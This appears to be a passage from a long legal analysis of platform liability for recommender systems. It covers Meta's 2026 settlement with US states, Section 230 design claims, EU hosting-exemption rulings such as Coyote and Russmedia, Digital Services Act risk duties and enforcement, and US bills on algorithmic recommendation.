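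Most of these promises fit *Lemmon* well, since Meta can enforce a time limit or mute a phone without looking at any posts. An exception is its promise to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which requires a person or software to judge what the posts contain. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block last only five unless YouTube and TikTok adopt similar ones. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

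The settlement does not establish that the states' legal theory was right, because a company may settle even a weak case to avoid a large risk. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join the settlement, but States Newsroom reported that Texas had negotiated its own deal for $1 billion. Massachusetts joined, so Campbell's suit will probably never reach a jury, but Wendlandt's reading of Section 230 still binds the state's courts.

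### Meta's petition over the Nevada ruling

Less than three weeks before the settlement, Meta had asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether design claims can avoid Section 230. Nevada had sued over Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, Meta's private messaging service. On 24 April 2026 the state's highest court refused to stop the suits. It relied on its 2025 decision in a case against TikTok, which held that Section 230 bars claims about the content of videos but not claims about "content-neutral design features". In May, the Supreme Court had refused to hear Meta's appeal in a separate case from Vermont.

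Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 7 August, argues, as Goldman does, that deciding how to present a work is part of publishing it. The Nevada court had treated the features as Meta's own choices, which took them outside Section 230, and then found them too inexpressive for the First Amendment to protect. The petition argues that both conclusions are wrong and that they contradict each other.

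A suit over product design can avoid both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, the First Amendment covers expression, and some design features are neither. When Meta designs its app to make a phone vibrate at midnight, the vibration expresses no opinion of Meta's or anyone else's. The objection to design suits is stronger when they target ranking, because a company that chooses which posts come first looks more like an editor than one that chooses when a phone buzzes.

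The petition also counted eight federal and state appeals courts on Meta's side and four, including Nevada's, against it. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) noted that many courts do not share the Massachusetts view. But in two of the decisions Meta relied on, *Force* and *Dyroff*, the plaintiffs blamed harm on what other users had posted, Hamas propaganda in one and a drug dealer's post in the other, so they would probably have lost in Massachusetts too. The courts disagree more about how to define a publisher than about who should win such cases, and their clearest conflict is over features like infinite scroll.

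The Supreme Court is unlikely to resolve that conflict in this case. Nevada joined the settlement on 26 August, for at least $184 million according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada wins $184M in settlement with Meta* (2026), and courts do not normally rule on settled disputes. The settlement did not end thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The next federal trial for a school district, Tucson Unified in Arizona, is due in January 2027. If the platforms lose, they can ask the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Section 230 covers endless feeds.

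## When a host loses its exemption in European Union law

If the restaurant were in Munich, the owner's complaint could expose the platform to liability. *Zeran* ruled out liability after notice for American platforms, but European Union law has applied a version of that liability since 2000. In the EU, a platform is exempt from liability for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, and it keeps the exemption if it then acts quickly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that the exemption covers only platforms that play a neutral role. In June 2026 it applied that condition to ranking algorithms, in words broad enough to cover most modern feeds.

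### Articles 6, 7 and 8 of the Digital Services Act

The exemption began as Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. The DSA kept the older regime more or less as it was, according to Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*. A company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if it meets either of two conditions:

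- It does not know that the material is illegal and, if someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
- Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it acts quickly to remove the material or block access to it.

The same conditions apply to counterfeit goods, copied films and libel. If a platform loses the exemption, the injured person still has to show that it is liable under ordinary law, which for defamation means the law of a particular country.

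A platform can learn of illegal content from a complaint or from its own checks, according to the DSA's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces. Under Article 16, a complaint gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the post is illegal. The restaurant owner's unsupported statement that she doesn't launder money might not meet that standard, but a court judgment in her favour would.

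Article 8 forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything they store or search generally for illegal activity, but governments can still give narrower orders. In a 2019 case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove copies of a post the courts had found illegal, and near-copies that software can identify without a fresh legal assessment. Victims can get reposts removed this way only after winning in court, not just by complaining.

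Article 7 addresses the problem that Prodigy faced in 1995. A host does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal material voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But once a host finds an illegal post, it knows about it and has to act, so a platform that searches thoroughly takes on more duties to remove posts than one that doesn't search.

European judges decide whether Article 6 exempts a platform by asking what it knew about the material and how much control it had over it. Unlike Section 230, Article 6 does not use the word "publisher" to define who is exempt, so judges have not had to decide whether matching posts to readers is publishing. The exemption also covers only liability for stored information, so a European lawsuit over infinite scroll would probably fall outside it.

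### Google, eBay and YouTube

The neutrality condition comes from *Google France* (2010). Google sold advertisers the right to have their links appear when someone searched for a chosen word. Some advertisers chose "Louis Vuitton" and led customers to sites selling imitations, and Louis Vuitton sued Google. The Court of Justice held that Google could use the hosting exemption if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew nor controlled what it stored. Taking payment, setting the terms of sale and matching advertisers' keywords to searches did not make Google's role active, but helping to write an advertisement or choose its keywords might. The Court left French judges to apply the test.

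The phrase came from recital 42 of the Directive, an explanatory passage in its preamble. Recital 42 was a doubtful basis for a rule about hosts because it describes companies that transmit information or store it briefly to speed up transmission. That objection is weaker now, because recital 18 of the DSA denies the exemption to a provider whose "active role" gives it knowledge or control.

In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), L'Oréal complained that eBay's users were selling counterfeit cosmetics and samples not meant for sale. The Court accepted that storing the listings and taking a fee were neutral, but eBay had also helped some sellers improve their listings and bought advertisements on Google to promote them. The Court held that a site that optimises the presentation of particular offers, or promotes them, plays an active role and loses the exemption for those offers only. Even a neutral site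 could be liable for damages if it knew of facts from which a diligent business would have recognised the illegality.

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which joined two copyright disputes, the Court did not read "promoting" so broadly that every recommender system would be active. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran a file-storage service. YouTube indexed videos automatically, provided a search box and recommended videos to people according to their profiles or preferences. The Court held that these features were not enough to show that YouTube had specific knowledge of illegal videos. YouTube knew that some users infringed copyright, but it would lose the exemption only if it knew about particular infringements. For the next five years, platforms could reasonably believe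 that a personalised feed was compatible with the hosting exemption.

### Russmedia and data protection

On 1 August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number (SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025)). The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

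Russmedia had done what Article 6 requires of a host. But the woman also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that the hosting exemption could not protect Russmedia from duties under that law. Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the site used the data (CJEU 2025, the Court's press release). Before publishing, a controller in that position must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life or health. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if not (PwC's *ECJ*).

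Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) argued that the ruling made it effectively impossible to run any site in the EU that carries users' posts. The judgment concerned sensitive data in advertisements, and Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that others have doubted how far it extends. But Techdirt has identified a real difficulty, because a site cannot know which advertisements contain sensitive data without checking them all. Social media posts often mention other people's health, politics and love lives, and the Court's reasoning gives no obvious reason to treat those posts differently.

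In *Russmedia*, the court imposed duties on a site for publishing an advertisement, whether or not the site ranked it. The court left the exemption in place for claims outside data protection.

### Coyote System and control by algorithm

Coyote System runs a French driving app whose users warn one another about roadside checks. French authorities can order such companies to temporarily stop passing on the warnings in a particular area, for instance during a counterterrorism operation. Coyote asked France's highest administrative court to annul the rule, arguing among other things that it required general monitoring. The Directive's ban on general monitoring covers only the kinds of intermediary that the Directive exempts from liability, and the relevant kind here was hosting. The Court of Justice therefore considered whether Coyote was a host, although the French judges had not asked about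 the exemption itself, according to the law firm Linklaters.

On 16 June 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held that knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing the exemption. A company can therefore lose it for material that nobody there has seen. An algorithm does not give the company control if it only categorises and indexes material to make it easier to find, but it does if it determines, "in the interest of the operator or its service", whether, how and in what order of priority to broadcast the material. A service with that control is not hosting, and the ban on general monitoring no longer protects it, according to the Court's digest in ACA-Europe (2026).

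This leaves the 2021 YouTube ruling formally intact. The judges said then that recommending videos does not give a platform specific knowledge of them, and they have now said that a platform can lose the exemption without knowledge. In practice, though, a platform gains little by showing that its feed gave it no knowledge of the content if the feed also proves that it controlled that content.

Coyote's software combined users' reports and left out those that other drivers had not confirmed. According to the law firm De Bandt, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that this created a new body of information. On his narrower view, which resembles the American material contribution test, Coyote had produced something of its own rather than only ranking its users' messages. The Court relied on control instead, and left French judges to decide whether the algorithm gave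 the company control.

The judges also said that France could restrict the warnings even if Coyote was a host, because software could block them without examining every message. They did not need to decide anything about ranking to reach that result. In *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, FitzGerald (2026) compares the exemption with Section 230 and complains that the Court severely weakened the exemption without a proper explanation.

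### What counts as control

Linklaters wrote that "any use of an automatic recommender or moderation system" may now end the hosting defence. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) replied that nobody should overstate the ruling, because the Court protected categorising and indexing. The Court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), omits both that protection and the words about the operator's interest, so it makes the ruling look broader than it is.

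Even with those limits, engagement ranking seems to be covered. In the worked example, the platform gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, which put post B above post A. A company that picks weights to keep people on its app is deciding the order of posts in its own interest. A feed that lists posts from followed accounts by date is easier to defend as indexing, and so is a search box, provided the platform doesn't favour results that earn it more money.

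Moderation is harder to classify, because a filter that hides abusive posts determines what the platform broadcasts, and the company may well install it to please advertisers. If such filtering counted as control, Europe would have recreated the rule in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a platform lost its protection because it deleted abusive posts. Article 7 weighs against that reading, and a month after *Coyote* the Court repeated that tools for detecting illegal videos do not make a platform active. Nobody has yet drawn the line between a filter that removes illegal posts and a ranking rule that pushes lawful but unpleasant ones down the feed.

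There is also a dispute about whether *Coyote* applies to the DSA, since the judges were interpreting the old Directive. The DSA defines an online platform as a hosting service that also disseminates material to the public, and it places separate duties on platforms' recommender systems, which suggests that its drafters expected hosts to recommend content. Osborne Clarke adds that in September 2025, in a case brought by the retailer Zalando, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, refused to apply the Directive's concept of an intermediary to the DSA. But a company can have the duties of a hosting service without qualifying for the exemption, and recital 18 of the DSA expressly provides that control removes it. The Court of Justice will probably apply the same test under Article 6, at least to the items that a platform promotes.

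If ranking a feed is enough to lose the exemption, the notice system will matter much less for large platforms. In its July ruling, the Court refused to treat a complaint as proof of an active role, because that would make the second condition of the exemption pointless. The same objection applies to a reading that puts every ranked feed outside the exemption before anyone complains. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, raises a concern about free expression. Without the exemption, platforms would also lose the protection of the ban on general monitoring, and governments could require them to check everything in their feeds.

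### Partner channels and scam advertisements

The Court of Justice's ruling of 16 July 2026 concerned a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, had imposed on Google over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. The videos' creator belonged to YouTube's Partner Programme, in which Google shares advertising revenue with successful channels. Before admitting a channel, Google examines its main theme, its newest or most viewed videos and data such as their titles. The Court held that this review gives Google specific knowledge of a channel's essential content, so Google cannot claim the exemption for the channel's videos (CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026)).

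The full judgment, in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), adds that it makes no difference whether people or software carry out the review. This partly answers a question that American advocates of distributor liability have to address, which is how a company can know what only its software has processed. But the Court stressed that the review went beyond the standard checks on every upload and was part of a business deal. It is therefore not clear that a recommender system's routine processing of each video counts as knowledge, though it may now count as control.

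National courts have moved fastest on advertising. On 17 September 2026 a German court held Meta liable for fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that used a company's logo and pictures of its founder to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. The court relied on how Meta's advertising algorithms work, according to *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks the court set an unrealistic standard and that governments should pursue the fraudsters.

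Her objection would be stronger if Meta could not tell which advertisements were suspicious. According to *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), internal documents obtained by Reuters indicate that Meta's systems detect many of them, but that Meta removes an advertisement only when the systems put the chance of fraud at 95 per cent. If the scores are accurate, nine in ten advertisements that score 90 per cent are frauds, and Meta keeps showing them. If courts accepted a high score as awareness, a rule based on knowledge could cover that conduct without any theory of control.

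### The restaurant owner in a European court

The table compares the owner's position if a platform can rank content and keep its exemption, as platforms assumed after the YouTube ruling, with her position if *Coyote* applies to Article 6. The answers are inferences from the Court's reasoning.

| How the accusation reached readers | If ranking leaves the exemption intact | If *Coyote* applies |
|---|---|---|
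| (a) On the author's page | Exempt until a sufficient complaint | Probably the same, since the platform only stores the post |
| (b) Found by search | Exempt until a sufficient complaint | Probably the same, unless the platform orders results for its own benefit |
| (c) Pushed into strangers' feeds | Exempt until a sufficient complaint | Not exempt, even before she complains |
| (d) Boosted for payment | Exempt until a sufficient complaint, unless the platform helped to shape or promote that advertisement | Not exempt if the platform's algorithm decides who sees it and when |

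The answers for (a) assume that a platform can lose the exemption for one use of a post and keep it for another. *L'Oréal* supports this, because eBay risked losing protection only for the offers it had promoted. But in *Coyote* the Court spoke of whether the service as a whole is hosting, so the platform could lose the exemption for the author's page too.

In (c), the owner could now seek damages for the 18,000 views before her complaint, which liability after notice would not cover. She would still have to satisfy her country's defamation law, and a court there might ask whether the platform had been careless in spreading an accusation it had never read. She may have another route under *Russmedia*, since the accusation is personal data about her. But an alleged crime is not among the sensitive categories in that case, and the GDPR covers data on criminal offences in a separate article,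 which the Court did not consider.

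## The Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk

Rulings like *Coyote* affect when an injured person can sue a platform over a post. The DSA also regulates recommender systems, whether or not the platform is liable for what its users post. The largest platforms must examine how their systems could harm people, reduce the risks they find and pay outside auditors to check the work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that don't comply.

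The case for such duties is that a feed can do harm through its overall pattern, which a lawsuit over one post does not address. If a teenager watches a few videos about loneliness and then gets hundreds more, a regulator can ask why the feed kept recommending them, even if no single video was unlawful. A platform that isn't liable for each post also has less reason to delete everything that draws a complaint, the danger Justice Brennan saw for bookshops. A regulator can also examine a ranking formula without first deciding whether ranking counts as publishing.

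Libel is another example. Suppose, using invented figures, that moderators found 1,000 posts on a platform defamatory last year, and that the feed had recommended 600 of them to strangers. The platform can rerun its rankings for those posts with a reply worth 1 point instead of 10. If only 200 would then have reached strangers, the heavy weight on replies accounts for much of the risk, and the platform should lower that weight or find another remedy. This test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether a new accusation is true.

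### Platforms with 45 million users

The duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They begin four months after the European Commission designates a service. The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 has 28 services, including YouTube with 416.6 million users, TikTok with 135.9 million and X with 115.1 million. It also includes Wikipedia and shops such as Amazon and Temu. The Commission added Reddit, the games platform Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine, on 31 August 2026. Their duties therefore start at the end of December.

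The threshold is based on a service's reach rather than the danger it poses, so a site that pushes violent material to five million people has none of these duties, although it must still handle complaints about illegal posts.

### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each designated company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do this every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act does not define "systemic", but it lists four categories of risk:

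- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of children;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how the design of its recommender systems, its moderation, its advertising and its use of data influence these risks. It must also consider regional and linguistic differences. A platform that accepted complaints only in English, as Facebook allegedly did in Myanmar, would have to assess how this affected people who speak other languages.

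Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The Act suggests measures such as changing the design of the service, testing and adapting recommender systems, and checking users' ages. The company has to weigh how each measure affects fundamental rights, including the harm that mass deletion could do to them.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the company's compliance at least once a year and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify taking other measures. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which is a weakness, though the Act bars auditors who have recently sold it other services and forbids fees that depend on the result. The company must later publish its risk assessment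 and the audit, but it may first remove confidential information.

Article 40 lets outsiders check the company's account of its risks. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a recommender system works. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, though the company can object on grounds such as trade secrecy. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also use data that is already public on the platform.

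Under Article 74, the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the limit would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, which is close to the guaranteed part of its ten-year settlement with the American states.

### What users can see and change

Article 27 covers all platforms except small ones, so a platform can fall under it with far fewer than 45 million users. Platforms must explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria they use to recommend material and why some count for more than others. A platform could comply by writing that replies matter more than likes because they show stronger interest. It would not have to publish the weights, though X has done so.

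Article 38 applies only to the designated services, which must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behaviour. The effect is limited because users get the personalised version unless they switch. The Act also doesn't specify what the alternative must be, so a service could list recent posts by date or rank posts by the number of replies each had drawn from all users. Ranking by replies uses no profile of the viewer, but it could still favour the accusation against the restaurant owner.

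### Enforcement up to December 2026

After opening proceedings, the Commission may send a company its provisional case, called preliminary findings. The company can inspect the file and reply. It can also offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them. Otherwise the Commission may issue a final decision and fine the company. The main cases stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

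| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025; X is challenging it in court |
| X | Recommender systems and the Grok chatbot | Investigation, widened in January 2026 |
| Temu | Risks from illegal goods | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Risks from illegal goods | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
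| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | Tools for reporting posts and appealing | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |

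The Commission has not yet fined a social-media company over its feed. Its fine on X concerned transparency, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found that X's paid blue tick misled users and exposed them to scams, that its archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, and that X obstructed researchers. X, its affiliate X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk each filed a case at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X also submitted a compliance plan, which the Commission accepted in July.

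*The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, divides the Commission's cases into those about transparency and those about assessing and reducing risk. Temu's fine belongs to the second group. It shows that the Commission will punish a poor risk assessment, at least when a marketplace fails to look for dangerous or counterfeit products, which are easier to identify than a feed that harms someone's mood.

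The February findings against TikTok were the first to concern the way a feed holds attention. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations put users into "autopilot mode". It said that TikTok had disregarded in its risk assessment how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

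The European Commission made much the same case against Meta in its July findings. The changes it proposed in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) go further than Meta's American settlement. It suggested that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, for adults as well, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". No American court or settlement described so far has called for Meta to change the goal of its ranking.

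The more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok's For You feed recommends. In November, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that this repetition can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. An American design claim on these facts would probably fail, but the Commission can pursue the complaint without treating any video as unlawful. A similar investigation into Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

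All these findings are provisional, and outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is because the published summaries leave out the internal data. X was fined 17 months after the preliminary findings against it, AliExpress after 13 months and Temu after 10. At that pace, a decision on Meta's design would come between May and December 2027, and appeals could add years.

The Commission has got faster results by negotiating. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and made a binding commitment in August. Meta took longer, making its commitments on 30 November 2026 in response to findings from October 2025. Users will need two clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, instead of the current 11 to 20, according to The Brussels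 Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta will also remove messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before filing a report, and let users explain their appeals when it removes or demotes a post. It has four months to comply.

### What the companies' assessments contain

A company that rates its own risks has an interest in finding them small or well controlled. The first published assessments give some support to that suspicion. Liberties and EPD, two European groups that campaign for civil rights and democracy, found that the assessments contained very little data on whether the companies' remedies worked, and that they differed so much in structure that readers could hardly compare platforms. The groups wanted the Commission to set a common format, but accepted that the lack of one at the start may have brought out problems that a rigid template would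 have missed.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 report the danger of "Concentrated Content", meaning similar videos that break no rule but may harm someone who watches many of them. But TikTok rates this danger only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, dangerous challenges and comparison with others. For the category as a whole, TikTok rates severity as medium-high and harm as likely, and it lowers the risk from medium-high to medium after accounting for its safeguards.

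TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is a set of "dispersion models", which break up runs of similar videos. The report doesn't include how many similar videos in a row they allow. TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so removal figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also counts how many people use its screen-time tools but doesn't show whether they then spend less time on the app. A proper test would run the feed with and without dispersion for similar groups of users and count the repeated videos in each. TikTok may have done this privately, but it isn't in the published evidence.

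Meta's record on scam advertisements suggests that repeating risk assessments doesn't necessarily improve them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's complaint includes Meta's failure to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission is right, four rounds of assessment and audit did not fix the problem.

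Regulators have also read the platforms' assessments generously. The national regulators' board and the Commission must report each year on the main systemic risks. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* says their first report, in November 2025, concluded that the platforms' measures were proving effective. Less than three months later, the Commission provisionally found TikTok's measures against compulsive use ineffective. The November report relied at least partly on what the companies had told regulators. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* traces one of its findings, that abuse on X leads users to censor themselves, to X's own assessment.

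At their best, assessments reveal problems that a company has little commercial reason to disclose. X reported that harassment silences its users because the law required it to look for such risks. But the disclosures are more useful as leads for investigators than as proof that a risk is under control.

### Vague duties

Julian Morgan accepts that compulsive design does serious harm, but argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Articles 34 and 35 are too vague to support the Commission's demands. EU law allows a penalty only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it required. The Act does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power under Article 35 to issue guidelines on reducing the risk of addictive design. Courts have added little precision. In 2025, in a case brought by Amazon, the General Court treated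 systemic risk as large-scale harm to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria used in financial regulation.

The Act gave companies more warning than Morgan allows, though less than Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, suggests in calling it "a clear framework". Its preamble names interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions" as a source of risk, and Article 35 lists adapting recommender systems among the remedies. Meta could foresee that it had to study compulsive scrolling, but not so easily that it had to switch off autoplay by default. A fine for ignoring evidence about teenagers' use at night would therefore be easier to defend in court than a fine for choosing a different remedy.

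Morgan also thinks the Commission uses preliminary findings as an opening bid, to win concessions before any court has tested its legal theory. The cases of TikTok Lite and Meta's reporting tools suggest the tactic works. Its drawback is that companies and officials settle the meaning of the law between themselves, so other platforms learn what one company agreed to without learning what Article 35 requires of them.

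Amnesty International worries instead that flexible duties let platforms make only minor changes. Its researchers found in two studies that TikTok's feed can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal material. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the November findings and asks for binding design rules. The Commission is preparing a separate consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which Isola expects may require effective controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll. Specific rules would address both Morgan's objection and Amnesty's. But they would work better for interface features such as autoplay than for ranking, since nobody has written a general rule for how many sad videos a feed may show.

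### Lawful speech and American objections

The risk categories cover much more than illegal posts. "Civic discourse" causes the most concern, because identifying a negative effect on public debate requires some idea of what good debate looks like, and a government has its own interest in how that is defined. A platform that fears a fine may bury political posts that regulators dislike. ADF International, a conservative legal group that supports X's appeal, calls the DSA "an online censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). US Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and a committee of the US House of Representatives has described the Act as a "Foreign Censorship Threat", according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet.

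The fine on X did not require it to remove anyone's opinions, so it is a poor example of censorship. The Act also requires platforms to assess risks to rights that include free expression, and Meta's new commitments make it easier for users to challenge a removal or demotion. The Commission has been cautious about civic discourse so far. It opened a case about TikTok and election risks in December 2024, after a disputed presidential vote in Romania, but none of its five later sets of preliminary findings against TikTok concerned elections. The reason may be the difficulty of proving harm to elections as much as restraint.

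The objection is stronger against the TikTok findings of November 2026, which concern lawful videos about sadness and body image. Spacing these videos out removes none of them, but the platform must first identify which ones are about sadness, and a teenager describing her recovery from depression may lose viewers too. Losing reach is a lighter burden than deletion, and platforms already limit reach for commercial reasons, but a public authority is still pressing a company to show some lawful subjects less often. The Commission could reduce the problem by asking TikTok to limit repetition whatever the subject, or to let users reset the feed themselves.

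American critics can also point out that the burden falls mainly on American organisations, which run about two-thirds of the designated services. But €750 million of the €870 million in fines that the Commission has imposed fell on Temu and AliExpress, which belong to Chinese companies. Politics may still affect the timing of cases. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published just before the fine on X, listed geopolitics among the reasons why the Commission had not yet fined anyone.

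### Whether a harmed person can sue

The fines go to the EU budget, not to the people a feed has harmed. But Article 54 gives "recipients of the service", meaning people who use it, a right to seek compensation under national law for loss caused by a breach of the Act. The restaurant owner would qualify if she had an account, but it is less clear that she would if she had never used the platform and only her customers saw the accusation.

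She would have a fairly simple claim if the platform ignored her properly reasoned complaint, because the DSA requires it to decide on complaints promptly and she could count the views that followed. A claim based on Article 34 or 35 would be much harder. The platform could argue that those duties protect the public and give no individual a right to damages, although Article 54 makes no such exception. She would then have to prove that a competent assessment would have led the platform to lower the weight on replies, and that this would have kept the accusation from reaching her customers. The company holds the evidence for that, and Article 40 gives access to regulators and approved researchers but not to claimants. A Commission decision against the platform would help her prove the breach, since national courts may not contradict it, but she would still have to show that the breach caused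 her to lose customers.

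## How a statute could separate hosting from recommending

Congress could end the American dispute by amending Section 230 to protect hosting but not recommending. The amendment would have to define recommending clearly enough for companies to know which features expose them to liability, and for judges to apply the definition early in a lawsuit. Members of Congress have drafted several definitions since 2021, but none has reached a vote. Brazil's Supreme Court has put into force a narrower rule that singles out paid promotion.

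### Three American definitions

In October 2021, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), and four House Democrats introduced the *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) in November 2025. In *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge traces their bill to the assassination of the conservative political figure Charlie Kirk.

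| | Dangerous Algorithms Act | Malicious Algorithms Act | Algorithm Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An algorithm ranks, promotes or similarly alters the display of a post that is directly relevant to the claim | An algorithm that relies on information about the individual makes a post materially more prominent | An automated system ranks or recommends posts or people using the user's personal data |
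| Size | More than 10 million monthly users | More than 5 million monthly users | For-profit social media with at least 1 million registered users |
| State of mind | None beyond what the claim itself requires | The platform knew or should have known that it was making a personalised recommendation, or made one recklessly | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable harm |
| Harm | Civil-rights conspiracies and international terrorism | Physical or severe emotional injury | Bodily injury or death |
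| Exemptions | Search; sorting on a basis obvious to a reasonable user, such as date, rating or views; internet infrastructure | Search; internet infrastructure | Sorting by date; the first results of a search; messaging, review, shopping, music and news services |

The two 2021 bills would only remove a defence, so an injured person would still need a valid claim under some other law. The Algorithm Accountability Act would also create a duty of care and let injured people sue for breach of it. It would void agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration.

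Under the Malicious Algorithms Act, a platform would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was making a personalised recommendation. It would not need to know that the post was false or dangerous. Any company that runs a personalised feed knows what the feed does, so this condition would protect almost nobody. Goldman, in *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals*, called the bill poorly drafted and aimed more at messaging.

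Its effect on hosting is a more serious flaw. If a personalised recommendation of a post materially contributes to a serious injury "to any person", Section 230(c)(1) stops applying "with respect to" that post. Under that wording, the platform would also lose its protection for storing the post on the author's page.

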